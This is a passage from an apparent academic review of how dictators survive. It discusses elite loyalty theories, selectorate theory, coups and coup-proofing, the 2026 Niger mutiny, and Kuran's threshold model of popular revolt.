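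Statistical evidence supports much of this. In Boix and Svolik's data, dictators with legislatures stayed in office for 8.5 years on average, and those without for 6.1. After controlling for income, growth and other conditions, they estimate that a legislature cuts the risk of a coup to about an eighth of what it would otherwise be. They also expected dictators who need fewer allies to have less use for a legislature. They used exports as a rough indicator of this need, since a ruler who controls a country's only mine can pay subordinates instead of courting notables. A dictator without a legislature had a 1 in 8 chance of creating one in a given year if the economy was diversified, and a 1 in 28 chance if it exported a single product. However, they found no clear link between legislatures and oil exports, although oil should be the best example of wealth a ruler can control alone.

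These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of legislatures. In the same data, dictators who seized power in a coup or civil war tended to abolish legislatures, while those who came to power in elections tended to keep them. Countries with legislatures may therefore have had calmer elites to begin with. The comparisons control for a country's wealth and type of dictatorship, but nobody can directly measure how much the members of an inner circle trust each other.

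Timoneda explains the same pattern differently in *Institutions as Signals*, arguing that a dictator who feels weak brings more people into the ruling coalition, which reduces the plotters' relative power, and then creates a visible institution to advertise his support. Plotters who see a full assembly hall may conclude that a coup would fail. Both accounts predict that rulers create institutions when they are weak and face fewer coups afterwards. They differ on whether the institution gives allies useful information about the ruler's conduct or mainly persuades them that he is strong. Evidence from inside the institution could help decide between them. The Politburo's members used its procedures to detect Khrushchev's moves against them, which supports Boix and Svolik's account in that case, but most legislatures in dictatorships have left no comparable record.

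### Why officers leave and party politicians stay

Councils and parties help an elite stay together, but the consequences of a split differ between regimes. Geddes (2004), in *Authoritarian Breakdown*, explains the difference by what the people around a ruler want. Most professional officers care more about the survival and unity of the army than about governing, whereas party politicians mostly want to hold office. Geddes models this as two simple games, each between a larger and a smaller faction. In the army game the larger faction would rather stay in barracks, and in the party game the larger faction is the leader's own. In the table, *a* is a faction's best outcome and *d* its worst.

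| Who is in government | Officers: smaller faction / larger faction | Party: rival faction / leader's faction |
|---|---|---|
| Both factions | *a* / *b* | *a* / *a* |
| Only the smaller or rival faction | *c* / *d* | *b* / *c* |
| Only the larger or leader's faction | *d* / *c* | *c* / *b* |
| Neither | *b* / *a* | *d* / *d* |

Factions of officers disagree about whether the army should govern, but each would rather go along with the other than act alone, which could set one part of the army against another. Neither faction therefore gains by leaving power, or by seizing it, without the other. This is why a military president who starts a return to civilian rule can usually take most of the officers with him, including many who would have preferred to stay in power. If a quarrel over policy or the presidency threatens to divide the army, returning to barracks together becomes an attractive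 way to end it.

Party politicians have no such second-best outcome, because each faction is better off in office than out, whatever the other does. The leader's faction also does better with its rivals inside, because a united party is more likely to keep power. Factions in a ruling party therefore quarrel about posts and policy without wanting to give up government, and most members avoid taking sides until they know who has won. They desert in large numbers only when they expect the party to lose power anyway.

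A personal ruler's circle faces a different choice, because the ruler moves first. He decides how much to share with a rival group, and its members then either support him or plot against him. Geddes reasons that he will give them just enough to prevent a plot. Suppose the group would gain 100 units from a successful plot and lose 50 from a failed one. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, plotting is worth −20 on average, so the group stays loyal even if it receives nothing. At 40 per cent, plotting is worth 10, and the ruler has to give the group at least that much. If he falls ill and his secret police become less effective, so that the chance rises to 60 per cent, he has to give 40 units to keep the same people loyal. His circle may therefore look entirely devoted for decades and break up within months when the money runs out or his death seems near.

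Elites' expectations about life after the regime matter as much as what they receive now. Officers can usually return to their careers. Former ruling parties have often remained important after democratisation, and in a number of African and ex-communist countries they returned to government at the second free election. Members of a personal ruler's circle are much less likely to be respected afterwards, and many who desert must go into exile. Geddes thinks this is why military governments tend to keep the agreements they make when they leave, while personal rulers break theirs at the first opportunity. The argument assumes that officers can return to their careers without being prosecuted. Geddes notes that prosecutions for human rights abuses were rare immediately after military rule, but officers who expected a trial would have a stronger reason to stay in power.

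The survival data fit these games. Holding income, growth, region and other factors constant, Geddes estimates that, compared with personalist regimes, military regimes are 3.6 times as likely to break down and party regimes a third as likely. Military regimes become unstable when growth falls below about 5 per cent a year, while the risk to party regimes begins to rise only when income falls by more than around 3 per cent a year. Growth has no clear effect on personalist regimes, perhaps because a dictator can keep paying a small circle while everyone else gets poorer. The differences in sensitivity to growth just miss the usual standard of statistical significance, so they are less certain than the differences in overall survival.

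Geddes also notes that scholars who studied Latin American military regimes found that the first moves towards democracy came from splits among the rulers, while those who studied Africa and Eastern Europe more often found pressure from outside the ruling group. The games predict this contrast, but Geddes designed them partly to explain it, so it is not an independent test of them. The games also assume that people work out their advantage and act on it. Song, in *Trends in Political Science Research*, a review of work published between 2018 and 2025, notes that recent studies give more weight to routine, accident and decisions that are not rational. For example, an official who has obeyed for twenty years may not recalculate at every minor sign that the ruler is weakening.

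### How replaceable supporters are

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in 2003, explains loyalty by how easily a new leader could do without each supporter. The selectorate, of size *S*, is everyone who formally has a part in choosing the leader, such as the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition, of size *W*, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. A member of the present coalition cannot be sure that a challenger would keep him on. If the challenger also needs *W* supporters and is equally likely to choose anyone in the selectorate, the member's chance of keeping his place is *W*/*S*.

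In a party of 10,000 where a leader needs 100 supporters, a supporter who helps to replace the leader has a 1 per cent chance of a place in the new coalition. In a royal family and its retainers who number 200, the chance is 50 per cent. If a place is worth 10 units a year, the supporter can expect 0.1 units a year after the change in the party, and 5 in the royal family. Unless a challenger offers a bribe for the coup itself, the party's leader can therefore pay his supporters very little to stay loyal and spend the rest as he likes. According to the theory, this is why leaders want a small coalition and a large pool of possible replacements. A party with millions of members provides the pool, even if its ordinary members never influence a decision.

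The theory's main attraction is that it describes democracies, party regimes and monarchies with the same two numbers, *W* and *S*. Geddes and colleagues agree that the people whose support a dictator needs are central to his survival, but they argue that the interests these people represent matter more than their number. For instance, a coup by officers from a different ethnic group may change a government's policies but not the size of its coalition. A military regime and a personalist one can also have the same *W* and *S*, although only the first restrains its leader.

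The objection also casts doubt on the calculation, which treats members of the selectorate as interchangeable. A challenger cannot replace the commander of the capital's garrison with any of 10,000 party members, because he needs someone the garrison will obey. If only three officers qualify, the commander's chance of keeping a job is far better than 1 per cent, which strengthens his bargaining position. The ratio probably describes clerks and minor officials better than the few people who could carry out a coup.

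Monarchies are another difficulty for selectorate theory. Because their selectorates are small, the theory predicts that their supporters will be expensive to keep and quick to change sides, but only about 2 per cent of monarchies fail each year. This does not refute the theory, because it is about loyalty to a leader, and a royal family can replace the king and keep the monarchy. Geddes and colleagues add that the original theory took the sizes of the selectorate and the winning coalition as given, so it could not explain why a regime changes.

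In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) treat institutions as something leaders can change. They estimate each leader's risks of revolution and coup, partly from the leader's health, and then relate these risks to later institutional change. They argue that leaders liberalise when the public is the greater threat and move towards dictatorship when insiders are. If so, the size of a leader's coalition depends partly on the dangers the leader has faced, and a simple comparison of large and small coalitions cannot show how size affects survival.

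### Powerful elites that fail to act

The theories so far suggest that a ruler should fear allies who hold ministries, regiments and seats in a legislature. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that such allies may still be unable to stop him if they are too divided. Officials from rival factions find it hard to learn what the others think, because they seldom meet in private and everyone professes loyalty in public. Even if they discover that they all want the ruler gone, they still have to agree on what should follow. The weaker faction has no guarantee that the stronger one will share power afterwards, so it may be safer with the ruler. The stronger faction knows this, and knows that the ruler can win over the weaker one with small rewards.

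Kaire measures an elite's capacity for collective action by adding its share of power to the product of that share and its cohesion, both scored from 0 to 1. An elite with a power score of 0.8 and a cohesion score of 0.1 gets 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.88. An elite with a power score of 0.5 and a cohesion score of 0.9 gets 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and is better able to restrain its ruler despite having less power. An elite with no power gets zero however united it is. Kaire puts North Korea close to this case, because almost everyone in the elite belongs to the same party but the leader shares very little power with them. Across 204 dictatorships between 1946 and 2017, power and cohesion were only weakly correlated, at 0.23, and in about 30 per cent of regimes one tended to fall as the other rose.

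Late PRI rule in Mexico is Kaire's main example. Reforms in 1977 and 1983 let genuine opposition parties into the system and gave more power to local authorities. More people now formally shared power, so the elite scores higher than ever in these years on one of the older measures of its strength. Yet presidents could push aside union leaders and oil bosses whom their predecessors had needed in order to govern. Miguel de la Madrid, president from 1982 to 1988, recalled the old guard learning that "they were not indispensable and that I had many options available". This supports Kaire's point about division, but it also fits selectorate theory, since the newcomers enlarged the pool from which a president could choose his allies.

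In Zimbabwe, by contrast, Robert Mugabe needed his party and army to fight rival movements in the 1980s and again in the 1990s, and he rewarded them with more power each time. These concessions kept him in office for almost forty years, but insiders eventually became strong enough to remove him.

Kaire tests the measure by using it to predict how far dictatorships violate human rights, on the assumption that a constrained ruler represses less. It predicts violations better than two earlier measures based only on how much power rulers share, and the relationship still appears when only 40 per cent of the data is used. This is good evidence that cohesion adds information, but weaker evidence that division prevents revolts, because the test does not measure whether elites challenged their rulers. The measure also treats the absence of internal conflict as a sign of a cohesive elite, although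 a country may be peaceful for other reasons. Kaire reduces this problem in the human rights test by controlling for violent conflict.

Even a united elite may fail to stop a ruler. If several powerful people would all benefit from stopping the ruler, each can hope that someone else will take the risk. This hope is more reasonable in a larger elite, so a ruler might become safer by giving real power to more people. A party's habits of consultation, a shared doctrine or years of fighting together in a revolution may help an elite overcome this problem by giving each member more reason to expect the others to act.

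Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy Part I* describes research by Leber and colleagues on China's three leadership transitions after Mao. The researchers emphasise the old guard, senior figures whose experience and networks allow them to restrain a new leader, but often only if they trust each other and coordinate. In 2012, Svolik could cite China as a country where key bodies met regularly and leadership changed according to rules. Since then, Xi Jinping has had the two-term limit on the presidency abolished and has taken a third term, although the Politburo still meets.

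Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that researchers should study personalisation, the concentration of authority in one leader, as a gradual process that can happen in any type of regime. A label such as "party regime" can hide this process for years. Personalisation may help the leader but harm the regime. In Kaire's account, the divisions that freed Mexico's presidents from their party also left its elite too weak to resist the public's demand for democracy. This fits Geddes, Wright and Frantz's finding that one-man rule shortens the life of party regimes. A ruler who expects to die in office may accept that risk, because most of the harm will fall on his successors.

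## Coups and the cost of guarding against them

Officials who want to remove a ruler by force need soldiers to join them or at least stand aside. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to seize power in 1962 and failed because too little of the army supported him. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count his attempt as a coup, which they define as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to unseat the sitting executive. Svolik used the word more broadly, for every removal by insiders. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. They exclude mutinies over food or pay unless the soldiers also try to remove the head of government. They also exclude rumoured plots, partly because governments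 invent them to justify repression.

### How often coups happen

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. By 2023 their list had grown to 491 attempts, 245 of them successful. Attempts were most common in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Africa and the Americas had more than two thirds of the attempts before 2011, while Europe had only 12.

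Coups have become common again in Africa. Seydou Ouattara, in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), lists six countries where the army has taken power since 2020: Burkina Faso, Gabon, Guinea, Mali, Niger and Sudan. The latest attempt in Powell and Thyne's coup dataset, a provisional entry, took place in Niger on 29 August 2026.

Other lists give different totals because they use different rules. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* covers 1945 to early 2026 and includes 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021) counts 477 military coups and attempts between 1950 and 2017, almost the same as Powell and Thyne's 475 for those years, but it drops 34 of their events and adds 37 others. The overall frequency of coups is therefore more certain than the record for any one country.

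Military regimes face by far the highest rate of coup attempts. The table combines Powell and Thyne's updated list with the regime types from Geddes and colleagues. The last column is approximate and assumes a total of 12,000 country-years.

| Type of regime | Share of all country-years | Share of all coup attempts | Attempts per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 5.6% | 22% | 16 |
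| Personalist | 13% | 23% | 7 |
| Party | 22.6% | 16.7% | 3 |
| All countries, including democracies | 100% | 100% | 4 |

Military regimes face about five times as many coup attempts a year as party regimes, which helps explain why military regimes are so short-lived. Some of the difference probably comes from poverty and earlier coups, which make both military rule and further coups more likely. Close to half of attempts succeed in all three types of regime.

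Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that the success rate stays near one half because plotters choose when to act. Suppose they gain *B* if they succeed and lose *C* if they fail, and the chance of success is *p*. The attempt is worth making if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that *p* must exceed *C*/(*B* + *C*). Plotters who fear failure as much as they value success need better than even odds, and those who fear it twice as much need better than two chances in three. If this is right, the success rate mostly reflects how much risk plotters will accept. A ruler who became much harder to overthrow would face fewer attempts, but those attempts might succeed just as often.

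### Why officers join the side they expect to win

When a coup begins, most officers are neither plotters nor committed defenders of the government, and the result depends on what they do. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh rejects older accounts of a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as an election among officers, which the more popular side wins. He studied the known attempts from 1950 to 2000 and examined seven in Ghana and the Soviet one of 1991 in detail. According to Orbach's review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice and that they had wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

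Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer does best by doing what he expects most of the others to do. Suppose that ending up on the winning side is worth 10 units to an officer and ending up on the losing side is worth minus 50. If he has no preference between the sides, he should join the plotters once he thinks they have more than a 50 per cent chance of winning. If he likes the government enough to value serving it at 6 units, the threshold rises only to 55 per cent, so an officer who mildly prefers the government will desert it almost as readily as one who has no preference.

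Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain. Singh thinks this is why they seize radio and television stations, and why a good broadcast announces that the coup has succeeded and that the rest of the army has accepted it, and spends little time on the government's crimes. Officers who believe the announcement go along with the coup, which makes it true. In 1991 the Soviet plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side persuaded people that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters. They began to doubt that their troops would obey, cancelled an assault on the parliament, and soon gave up.

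The theory also explains why higher-ranking plotters succeed more often. Singh divides plots into those from the top of the army, usually led by generals; the middle, led by majors and colonels who command the fighting units; and the bottom, led by enlisted men and junior officers up to captain. In his data, about two thirds of plots from the top succeeded, compared with about two fifths from the middle and fewer than a third from the bottom. Generals often command no troops directly, but they can call a meeting, issue orders through the normal channels and make a coup look like a decision the army has already taken. Colonels command troops but lack this authority. Captains have to seize buildings by surprise and hope that others follow, and this is more likely to lead to bloodshed.

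Some of this difference may come from selection. A general can sound out his colleagues before he acts and drop the plan if they object, whereas a captain who asks around is likely to be imprisoned. Coups from the top that would have failed may therefore be missing from the data because nobody launched them.

Orbach accepts the theory in general but thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. In July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and overthrow his government. They assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them, but this stopped being believable once it was clear Hitler had survived, because both sides assumed ordinary soldiers would not act against him while he lived. In Japan in February 1936, the army's leaders were divided over a revolt by junior officers until the emperor ordered them to put it down, after which nobody important could support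 the rebels.

These cases fit the calculation above if one number changes. An officer who values serving the ruler at 60 units instead of 6 won't join the plotters unless he is certain that they will win. Legitimacy can protect a ruler even if only part of the army believes in him, because the officers who don't believe know that many of their colleagues and soldiers do. The Ghanaian interviews suggest that few governments there had this advantage, and seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana.

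The political standing of the plotters also affects what happens to the regime. Albrecht and his co-authors class officers as insiders if they already belong to the political elite and as outsiders if they do not, whatever their rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he helped to overthrow Egypt's king in 1952 and when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954, but by 1954 he belonged to the ruling junta. Coups by insiders are much more likely to succeed, and in dictatorships they usually rearrange the elite without ending authoritarian rule. Successful coups by outsiders can bring down the whole regime, and sometimes open the way to democracy. Outsiders led 286 of the 477 attempts, or 60 per cent. In *Coup leaders*, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023) find that senior officers are the largest single group of coup leaders. The two findings are compatible because a general can be a political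 outsider.

### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler who gives his army enough weapons to defeat rebels or invaders also gives it enough to overthrow him. If he keeps the army weak, he is safer from his officers but may lose to his other enemies. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and it implies that a coercive regime can't make itself safe just by adding force.

R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argued in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) that the problem is weaker than most scholars had thought. An army that seizes power also inherits the state's enemies, so it has to defeat the ruler and then those enemies. The stronger the enemies are, the less attractive a coup becomes.

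In a hypothetical example, controlling the state is worth 100 units, and the ruler pays the army 30 if the state survives. A coup has a 60 per cent chance of overthrowing the ruler, but the fighting leaves the army less able to deal with the enemy.

| | Weak enemy | Strong enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a loyal army defeats the enemy | 95% | 60% |
| Chance that it defeats the enemy after a coup | 90% | 25% |
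| Average value of loyalty to the army | 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 | 0.60 × 30 = 18 |
| Average value of a coup to the army | 0.60 × 0.90 × 100 = 54 | 0.60 × 0.25 × 100 = 15 |

The army stays loyal when it faces the strong enemy, although its pay is the same as when it faces the weak one and it would be just as likely to overthrow the ruler if it tried. Against the weak enemy, the ruler can keep the army loyal by raising its pay to about 57 units. He could also shrink the army, since he doesn't need a large one to defeat a weak enemy.

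McMahon and Slantchev think the real danger comes from uncertainty. A ruler who overestimates an enemy may build a large army and assume fear of the enemy will keep it loyal. If the officers know the enemy is weak, they have less reason to be loyal than he thinks. This is a useful correction, but the model treats the army as a single actor that shares the rewards and dangers of war, when in fact a guard battalion may live comfortably in the capital while other soldiers die at the front.

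### What coup-proofing prevents and what it costs

Rulers who don't trust their armies take measures to make coups harder, a practice scholars call coup-proofing. Most of these measures make it harder for officers to coordinate or give them more to lose if the ruler falls.

| Measure | How it hinders a coup | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rival armed forces | Plotters must defeat or win over a second force | Resentment in the army, and a risk of prolonged fighting |
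| Appointing relatives, party loyalists or members of one ethnic group | Commanders expect to fall with the ruler | Less able commanders, and rebellion by excluded groups |
| Rotation and purges | Officers can't build a personal following | Loss of experience, and a motive for threatened officers to strike first |
| Surveillance and divided commands | Plotters can't safely talk or act together | Units can't coordinate well in battle either |
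| High pay and privileges | Officers have more to lose | Expense, and envy among less favoured units |
| Foreign protectors | Plotters must fight troops outside the national army | Dependence on another government |

Rival forces, such as presidential guards, militarised police and party militias, are the most carefully studied. Erica De Bruin examined them using data from 1960 to 2010 in an article, *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), and a book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). She found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who have such forces, because a separate force has its own commanders and reasons to resist. However, she found no clear evidence that rival forces deter attempts. An attempt becomes more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force, as officers try to act before they lose influence. In the book, she also found that coups against rulers with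 rival forces are more likely to turn into civil wars.

These results are hard to reconcile with Capozza's argument. If plotters judged their chances well, they would attempt fewer coups against a strong presidential guard, and the success rate would hardly change. De Bruin found nearly the opposite. Plotters may misjudge how hard a guard will fight, or some may act because they expect to lose their careers or lives if they wait.

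Fear of dismissal is a common motive for coups. Idi Amin overthrew Uganda's president Milton Obote in 1971 as Obote was trying to remove him from command of the army. A purge is therefore safest when the ruler is already strong enough to prevent retaliation, but by then he may have less need of it. Capozza similarly concludes that terror protects a regime when it is selective but brings it down when it is indiscriminate. Indiscriminate terror probably has this effect because an officer who expects to be shot whatever he does has nothing to lose by joining a plot.

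Officers from the ruler's own ethnic group may be loyal because they expect his successor to dismiss them. John Mukum Mbaku, in an article for The Conversation republished by allAfrica (2026), cites Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria as countries where elites have filled top security posts with members of their own ethnic groups. He warns that a coup in such a country can lead marginalised groups to take up arms to protect themselves. According to Philip Roessler's *The Enemy Within* (2011), African rulers who excluded rival ethnic groups from central government reduced the risk that these groups would stage a coup but increased the risk that they would start a civil war. A ruler may prefer the risk of civil war because a rebellion in a distant province gives him more time to respond than a coup in the capital, but excluding rivals makes the regime safer only if he can win the war.

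Coup-proofing can make it harder to win wars of any kind. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares how armies fought in the Vietnam War and the Iran–Iraq War. Saddam Hussein had promoted officers for loyalty, restricted training and kept tight control over decisions, which helped to prevent plots. His army had more modern weapons than Iran's but fought badly for years. After serious defeats in 1986, he let many commanders train their troops properly and make more of their own decisions, and in 1988 they won a series of major battles. Foreign support and Iran's exhaustion also contributed to these victories, so it's unclear exactly how much the earlier restrictions had weakened the army. But Iraq was fighting the same enemy with largely the same population and equipment, so the change over time is better evidence than a comparison between countries. The case also fits McMahon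 and Slantchev's argument, since Saddam trusted his officers with more power when the foreign threat was greatest.

### Whether one coup leads to another

Coups are concentrated in a few countries. Ten countries account for 29 per cent of the attempts in Powell and Thyne's list up to 2023. Bolivia had 23 attempts between 1950 and 1984, while Mexico had none in the whole period. This could mean that each coup makes the next one more likely, or that the same conditions keep producing coups in the same places.

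John Londregan and Keith Poole tried to separate these explanations in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), which covered 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. They found that coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest. Even after accounting for income and growth, they found that a country was more likely to have another coup for up to six years after the last one, a pattern they called the coup trap.

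A successful coup could make another more likely. Other officers learn from it that the army will accept one, and it destroys any existing rules for deciding who governs. The new rulers have a weaker claim to obedience because they took power by disobeying orders themselves. Coups can also prolong the poverty that helps to cause them. Mbaku cites a 2026 International Monetary Fund estimate that a coup can reduce economic growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year.

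The evidence for a trap is weaker than the evidence about poverty. Controlling for income doesn't account for everything else that might make a country prone to coups, such as a long-standing feud within its officer corps, and the effect of earlier coups disappears in some models that also control for regime type. Countries can escape any such trap, since Bolivia and Argentina, the two countries with the most attempts, have had very few since the 1980s.

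### Whether public support deters plotters

If officers only want to join the winning side, public support for a government should make little difference to them. Singh concludes that plotters' popularity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a coup to succeed, and that civilians matter only if they can influence officers.

The failed coup in Turkey in 2016 shows how civilians might affect the outcome. The plotters occupied a major television station and broadcast their victory, as Singh's theory implies they should, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was still free and addressed the country through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach takes this as evidence against Singh's view of civilians. The events are also compatible with the coordination theory, because visible resistance gives undecided officers a reason to expect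 the coup to fail. On that account, public support would protect a government if people showed it quickly enough for the army to notice.

Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer, in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (2003), found that coups were less likely in countries with legitimate governments and strong civic organisations. But they had to infer legitimacy from a country's political institutions rather than measure what people believed.

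Plotters behave as if public opinion matters. Ouattara notes that the leaders of the recent African coups all gave similar justifications, claiming that corruption had ruined the state and that the civilian government had lost its legitimacy. Crowds celebrated the coups in Bamako, Conakry, Ouagadougou and Niamey. These celebrations are weak evidence about why the coups succeeded, because they came after the soldiers had won, and some people may have cheered out of prudence. Public opinion more likely had its effect earlier, because officers considering a plot against an unpopular president had little reason to expect that anyone would come out to defend him.

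### Niger, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, General Abdourahamane Tchiani overthrew Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, whose presidential guard he commanded. The coup is a clear example of the guardianship dilemma. Tchiani justified it by saying that Bazoum had failed to protect the country from jihadist groups. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the political scientist Salah Ben Hammou reports that security then steadily worsened, with civilian and military casualties approaching 2,000 in 2025 alone. Tchiani meanwhile dissolved the political parties, promoted officers with personal ties to him and extended his rule until at least 2030.

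Discontent in the army was visible well before the revolt in the capital. Early in 2025 soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over poor living conditions and a lack of supplies, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. Later that year a junior officer openly confronted a leading member of the junta about how it was conducting the war. In August 2026, about a week before the revolt, an attack in the southern Dosso region reportedly killed at least 18 soldiers.

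Shooting began around midnight on 28 August at Niamey's airport, where soldiers had taken some colleagues hostage at an air base. State media spoke of "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). Other rebels attacked near the presidential palace, 12 kilometres away, and at the state television station. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) quotes analysts who say most of the mutineers had been fighting jihadists, and a European diplomat who says they were trying to rally troops stationed outside the city.

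Niger's defence ministry called the revolt a "spontaneous outburst", which would make it a mutiny. The researcher Yvan Guichaoua, interviewed in allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026), thinks it was more likely a coup, because plotters have traditionally attacked the palace, the broadcaster and the airport. He says nobody has yet established who commanded the rebels or whether senior officers were involved.

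The day went much as Singh's theory would predict for a plot by younger soldiers. They had numbers and determination, but no general publicly announced that the army had changed sides, and they failed to take the television station. Guichaoua says that for much of the day it was unclear which side the Republican Guard, a separate force reportedly stationed at the station, would support, and that many people were waiting to see what would happen. A convincing broadcast by the mutineers might have persuaded them. Instead, state television later showed the captured mutineers, making it clear to any remaining sympathisers that the attempt had failed.

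Tchiani's coup-proofing narrowly succeeded. His well-equipped presidential guard held the palace, though the mutineers outnumbered it. ABC News' *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* (2026) reports analysts' view that the outcome of the fight for the air base was uncertain until Russian troops joined in. These troops belonged to the Africa Corps, a Russian defence ministry force with only an estimated 200 to 300 people in Niger. They intervened on the ground and from the air, and reportedly used explosive drones to make some of the rebels surrender.

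The revolt doesn't fit McMahon and Slantchev's expectation that a dangerous enemy makes an army loyal. The jihadist threat was severe and growing, yet the soldiers who faced it most directly were the ones who rebelled. They may have thought the junta was losing the war and that new leaders would improve their chances. Guichaoua also mentions a theory that they resented facing more danger than other, more privileged units. In either case, front-line troops faced the threat while officers in the capital received the rewards, and a model with a single army leaves out this division.

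Foreign troops offer Tchiani a partial way around the guardianship dilemma. A few hundred Russians can save a ruler of Niger, but they would find it very hard to govern in his place. Their help depends only on whether Moscow still finds him useful, not on whether Nigeriens think he has a right to rule. Wassim Nasr, a researcher at the Soufan Center, says that the Africa Corps puts keeping regimes in power ahead of fighting jihadists. If the junta also responds to the revolt by moving more of its best troops and equipment to the capital, the soldiers at the front will have even more reason to rebel.

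## Popular revolt and the loyalty of soldiers and police

Popular uprisings removed only 32 of the 303 dictators in Svolik's count of those who lost power against their will. But a successful uprising usually ends the regime as well, whereas a palace coup may replace only the leader. *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl 2024) attributes most regime changes in dictatorships to uprisings and elections. Yet many unpopular dictatorships go for decades without a serious revolt. Fear is one reason, but it doesn't explain why the quiet can end within weeks, as it did in much of Eastern Europe in 1989.

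### Why discontented people stay at home

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) uses preference falsification, or lying about one's political views, to explain why a population can stay quiet for a long time and then suddenly revolt. People who publicly support the government gain rewards and avoid punishment, and these advantages grow as more people support it. But people who lie about their views also lose some integrity, and this loss is greatest for those who hate the government most. One person can hardly affect who governs, so Kuran assumes that people ignore the political outcome and weigh only these personal gains and losses. Each person then has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before they will join.

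The best-known example has ten people, whose thresholds appear in the first row of the table. The first person protests whatever the others do, which puts 10 per cent of the population on the street. Nobody else will join at 10 per cent, so the protest stops there. Suppose a bad experience with the police then lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10 per cent. The second person joins, which raises the total to 20 per cent and brings in the third, and so on until nine are protesting. The tenth stays out because their threshold is 100 per cent.

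| Situation | Thresholds (per cent) | Protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| The second person becomes a little bolder | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |
| The seven most cautious people become much bolder instead | 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1 |
| As in the second row, but the police jail the first person | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 0 |
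| As in the second row, but harsher punishment raises the other nine thresholds by 10 points | 0, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, never | 1 |
| As in the second row, but censorship hides half the protesters | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |

The third row extends the example. The average threshold falls from 47 to 18 per cent, so people are much more willing to revolt, but nothing visible happens. In the second row, the average falls only to 46 per cent and almost everyone protests.

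The last three rows show how repression can prevent a revolt without making anyone like the government more. The government can remove the few people who would start the revolt, make joining it riskier, or keep people from learning how many others agree with them.

Choulis and colleagues explain that organisers in a dictatorship have to communicate, raise money, train people and find safe places to meet, which gives secret police informers many chances to find them. The police can then arrest particular organisers instead of punishing whole towns. The reputation of the secret police also makes other people less willing to join a group or confide in a friend. This work requires huge networks of informers. The Soviet NKVD had about 500,000 as early as 1934, and Romania's Securitate had 450,000 by 1989, or about one for every fifty Romanians.

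### The surprise of 1989 and the limits of prediction

In January 1989 East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, said that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in fifty or even a hundred years if the reasons for it remained. The weekly marches in Leipzig grew from a few thousand people in September to about 70,000 on 9 October, and the Wall opened a month later. The Allensbach Institute, a polling organisation, afterwards asked East Germans whether a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution. Five per cent said yes, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

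The threshold model explains how this could happen. Most East Germans who disliked the government had hidden their views, so they misled each other as well as the police. Susanne Lohmann, who studied the Leipzig marches, argued that people realized how widespread the discontent was only when they saw the crowds. Kuran finds that earlier revolutions were also a surprise. Sixteen months before Iran's monarchy fell, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against the Shah from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive the unrest.

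People learned more about each other's views in 1989, but protest had also become less dangerous. Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the communist governments of Eastern Europe, and Poland and Hungary had already begun to give up one-party rule. Kuran's theory can treat the reduced danger as a fall in people's thresholds for joining a protest, but then the cascade explains the speed of the collapse better than its cause.

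The model also depends on people caring about more than material rewards. Saxonberg (1999), in *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models*, notes that the Czechoslovak demonstrations of 1989 took place after working hours and that people seldom marched to them from their workplaces in organised groups. Nobody could record who came or punish those who stayed at home. The crowds are therefore hard to explain if people protest only for selective rewards. Kuran's theory explains them better because it includes the relief of no longer having to lie.

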